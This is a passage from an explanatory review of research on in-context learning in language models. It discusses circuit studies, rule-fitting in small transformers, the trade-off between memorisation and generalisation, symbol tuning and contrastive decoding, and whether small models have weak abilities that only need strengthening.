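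Gao and Gao then inserted the missing class information into the model's state at the labels and at the end of the prompt. Accuracy on the parity prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could evidently use the information once it was there. They conclude that what a model already represents limits what it can learn from examples. They call the evidence for this correlational, because they compared rules that happened to succeed with rules that happened to fail.

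This lookup can attach new names to categories the model already represents, but it can't form new categories. If larger models represent more categories, the lookup will work on more tasks, which would widen the few-shot advantage without any change in how models use examples.

The limit may not hold for every kind of in-context learning. Gao and Gao found no step resembling fitting a rule to data in their setting, but they studied only the choice between two labels. Akata and colleagues showed Qwen models random curves, where the answer is a number that may not be in the prompt and so can't be produced by copying a stored label.

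### Small networks that fit rules

Transformers can learn to fit rules to examples in a prompt if they are trained to. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer without any text. It had 9.5 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the smallest GPT-3 model. Each prompt gave lists of 20 numbers, each with a weighted sum of its numbers. The weights were hidden and changed from prompt to prompt, and the network had to predict the sum for a new list.

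With 20 examples there are as many equations as unknown weights, so least squares, the standard method for such problems, finds the weights exactly. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, where always answering zero would give an error of 1. The network can't have been recalling weights from training, because Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million sets it had seen would give an error of about 0.2.

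The task resembles the linear classification test on which the largest Codex model did only modestly well, though that test was harder because its examples didn't give the totals. Still, a network trained from scratch in half a million steps did the basic computation almost perfectly, so size was not the obstacle.

Garg and colleagues found that larger networks generally made smaller errors, especially on problems with more weights and on prompts unlike those in training. They leave open whether large language models use examples the same way these networks do.

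In a similar experiment on their own task, Gao and Gao trained a network of only 3.4 million parameters on artificial sentences with arbitrary labels that changed with every prompt. It learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps. Its margins were close to 10, far above those of the Qwen models, and it developed the same kind of stored classes and readers. It developed a gate only when the researchers made copying useless on prompts without repeated labels. The training data therefore determined even which parts the network developed.

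### Variety in training and the pull of memorisation

A network trained on many tasks can do well in two ways. It can memorise the tasks and use the examples to work out which one it faces, which is task location in the strictest sense, or it can learn a general method that also works on new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that which of these a network does depends on the number of different training tasks. They used a problem like that of Garg and colleagues, with 8 weights, some noise and up to 16 examples, and counted each set of weights as one task.

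When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only the tasks it has seen. It did very well on those and badly on new ones. With more tasks it drew closer to ridge regression, the best method for any set of weights. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training on the same tasks. This made it rely more on the memorised tasks below a threshold number of tasks, and made it more general above that number. For a network with eight layers, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

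A smaller network with four layers needed only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised that threshold, but widening the eight-layer network did not. So, up to a point, a larger network needs more varied training tasks before it stops relying on memorised ones, which is the opposite of what the phrase "acquired at scale" suggests.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better, but it is more complicated because the network has to store every task. Their formula for the log-odds that a network memorises is:

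η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than the general method does. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of memorising and of the general method. The researchers estimated them by compressing a program for each, and fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained networks.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network uses the general method. As N grows, the advantage of memorising also grows and can outweigh the complexity term, so a network can learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability. With more tasks, K_M is larger and the switch to memorising comes much later. The formula has only three adjustable constants, but its estimates of when networks memorise had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the networks' behaviour on three kinds of problem.

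Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents with a smaller β, meaning a lower penalty for complexity. Unlike Raventós and colleagues, they found that even with very varied training, networks slowly moved towards memorising as training went on.

These results partly support the conjecture in Gwern's essay that varied text pushes a model from memorised fragments to a general procedure. They don't support the suggestion that GPT-2 was too small to learn one, since far smaller networks learned general procedures. But the comparison with language is loose, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. The eight GPT-3 models trained on the same mixture of text, so if the same trade-off applied to them, the smallest would have been pushed hardest towards a general procedure. It may have lacked the capacity to carry one out well while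 also learning everything else in the text.

### Training existing models on arbitrary labels

Further training can also improve how a language model uses examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 text datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the models could do the tasks only by using the examples. Most of the effect came within 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, compared with 21,000 to 40,000 for the original instruction tuning.

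The researchers then tested the models on eleven other datasets, with four examples per class and labels that did not appear in training. The table shows average accuracy. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels, with an instruction | 42.4 | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| after symbol tuning | 58.2 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| Arbitrary labels, no instruction | 44.2 | 50.5 | 58.1 |
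| after symbol tuning | 52.8 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Real labels, with an instruction | 63.9 | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| after symbol tuning | 57.6 | 75.5 | 84.4 |

With arbitrary labels, tuning took the 8-billion-parameter model from guessing to a slightly higher score than the untuned 62-billion one. The tuned 62-billion model likewise passed the untuned 540-billion one. On list puzzles, such as removing the last item, tuning raised the smallest model's score by 18.2 points and the largest's by 3.6, even though the tuning data contained no such puzzles.

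Size still mattered afterwards. With arbitrary labels and an instruction, the gap between the smallest and largest models shrank only from 28.3 points to 21.8. The smallest model's gains also came with a loss of 6.3 points with real labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that it overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge.

As with BERT-Large, the training may have created the ability, so these gains don't prove that the small model already had it. The results with flipped labels are clearer evidence. Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, yet it raised accuracy on them by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points for the smallest to the largest model, respectively. This returned the models to the level of the original PaLM models, before instruction tuning, or slightly above it. Symbol tuning therefore probably restored something that instruction tuning had suppressed. On average, though, the tuned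 models still did no better than guessing.

### Strengthening the examples without training

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, avoid the problem of training altogether. They run a model twice, once with the correct examples and once with the same labels attached to inputs from a different class. If z is the model's set of scores for the possible answers in the run with correct examples, and z⁻ is the set in the other run, the final scores are:

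z + α(z − z⁻)

The difference between the runs shows how much the pairing of inputs with labels affects the answer. The method adds that difference back in, with α set to 1.

With two labels, the mismatched examples are ones with flipped labels. As before, let p be the pull of the label words in log-odds and e the pull of the examples. The correct run gives p + e and the mismatched run gives p − e, so the combined score is p + 3e. The method triples the weight of the examples and leaves the weight of the label words unchanged.

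Peng and colleagues tried it on six base models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, using 16 examples and seven classification tasks. The average gain was between 1.7 and 3.1 points, with no clear trend by size, but the tasks differed a great deal:

| Task | Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen2 0.5B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence | Ordinary | 72.8 | 94.0 | 62.2 | 82.3 |
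| | Contrastive | 84.9 | 95.9 | 70.6 | 89.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Ordinary | 89.8 | 96.7 | 87.9 | 96.0 |
| | Contrastive | 90.6 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| Question and answer match (QNLI) | Ordinary | 53.5 | 60.3 | 52.5 | 71.4 |
| | Contrastive | 54.1 | 65.9 | 53.3 | 73.4 |

The method reveals a hidden ability in small models to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. It didn't change the weights, so the information behind the additional correct answers was already affecting the model's predictions, but too weakly to decide them. The gap between the two Llama models fell from 21.2 points to 11.0. The method helped little on film reviews, presumably because the label words already lead to the right answer.

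On QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, the two smallest models stayed close to chance, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 5.6 points. Strengthening the examples can't help if the model gets nothing useful from them. These results fit Gao and Gao's conclusion about what a model already represents, and suggest that on this task the larger models had something the small ones lacked.

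The size of the gain also depends on how researchers make the mismatched examples. When Peng and colleagues changed the labels instead of the inputs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 77.3%, compared with its ordinary 77.6%. They had expected this variant to add a bias of its own, which means the difference between the two runs doesn't measure only what the model learned from the pairs.

Krishna Kumar takes both symbol tuning and contrastive decoding as signs that ordinary in-context learning can't overcome the meaning of labels. That may be true of a small model's answers, but contrastive decoding suggests a way to test whether the learning itself is missing. In the flipped-label calculation, the invented small model had p = 2 and e = 1 and followed the usual label meanings 73% of the time. Tripling e would make it follow the flipped examples 73% of the time instead. Peng and colleagues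 used only correctly labelled prompts, so the test still has to be run on real models.

### Present but too weak

Gao and Gao draw a broader lesson from their four models. They say that if other abilities that seem to switch on with size work the same way, it would be more useful to measure how the strengths of existing parts change than to look for a part that small models lack. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) gives some independent support. It used prompts that paired names with things, and copied internal activity from one prompt into another. The general kind of answer, such as a food rather than a sport, carried over in every trial. A specific pairing, such as Tim with basketball, was also present in the copied activity but carried over in only 62% of trials, and it failed more often where the model's prior was strong.

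Training can greatly increase these strengths without making the model larger. On prompts with real words as labels, the pull of the examples was 2.9 in the base version of Qwen3-4B and 7.3 in the instruction-tuned version, well above the 3.9 in the base model with 8 billion parameters. The pull of word meaning rose by about as much, from 2.5 to 6.8, so the tuned model was hardly better at following flipped labels.

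Unless "weak" has limits, the strong elicitation view is impossible to refute, because almost any trace of a pattern would count as a weak ability. Of the three standards for having an ability, the smallest Qwen model clearly meets the one that requires only a representation inside the model. Whether it meets the other two depends on the task. A fair requirement for a weak ability would be that strengthening the parts a small model already has, without adding information, brings its answers close to a large model's. Small models partly meet this requirement when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, but fail it on QNLI.

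Strength also depends on more than the size of the readers' output. Gao and Gao doubled the output of three readers in Qwen3-4B and the margin rose by 0.25 to 0.40, but multiplying the output by eight made the model worse. When they ablated seventeen other readers, no amplification they tried on the remaining three made up for the loss, so the seventeen carried information that the three didn't have. A larger model, which spreads the reading over more heads, may therefore gain information as well as a larger output.

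The account also predicts gradual growth, since the margins rise steadily from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. GPT-3's gain on analogy questions was sudden, though noise could have hidden a weak effect at smaller sizes. Either steadily growing strength or a new ability could produce that jump.
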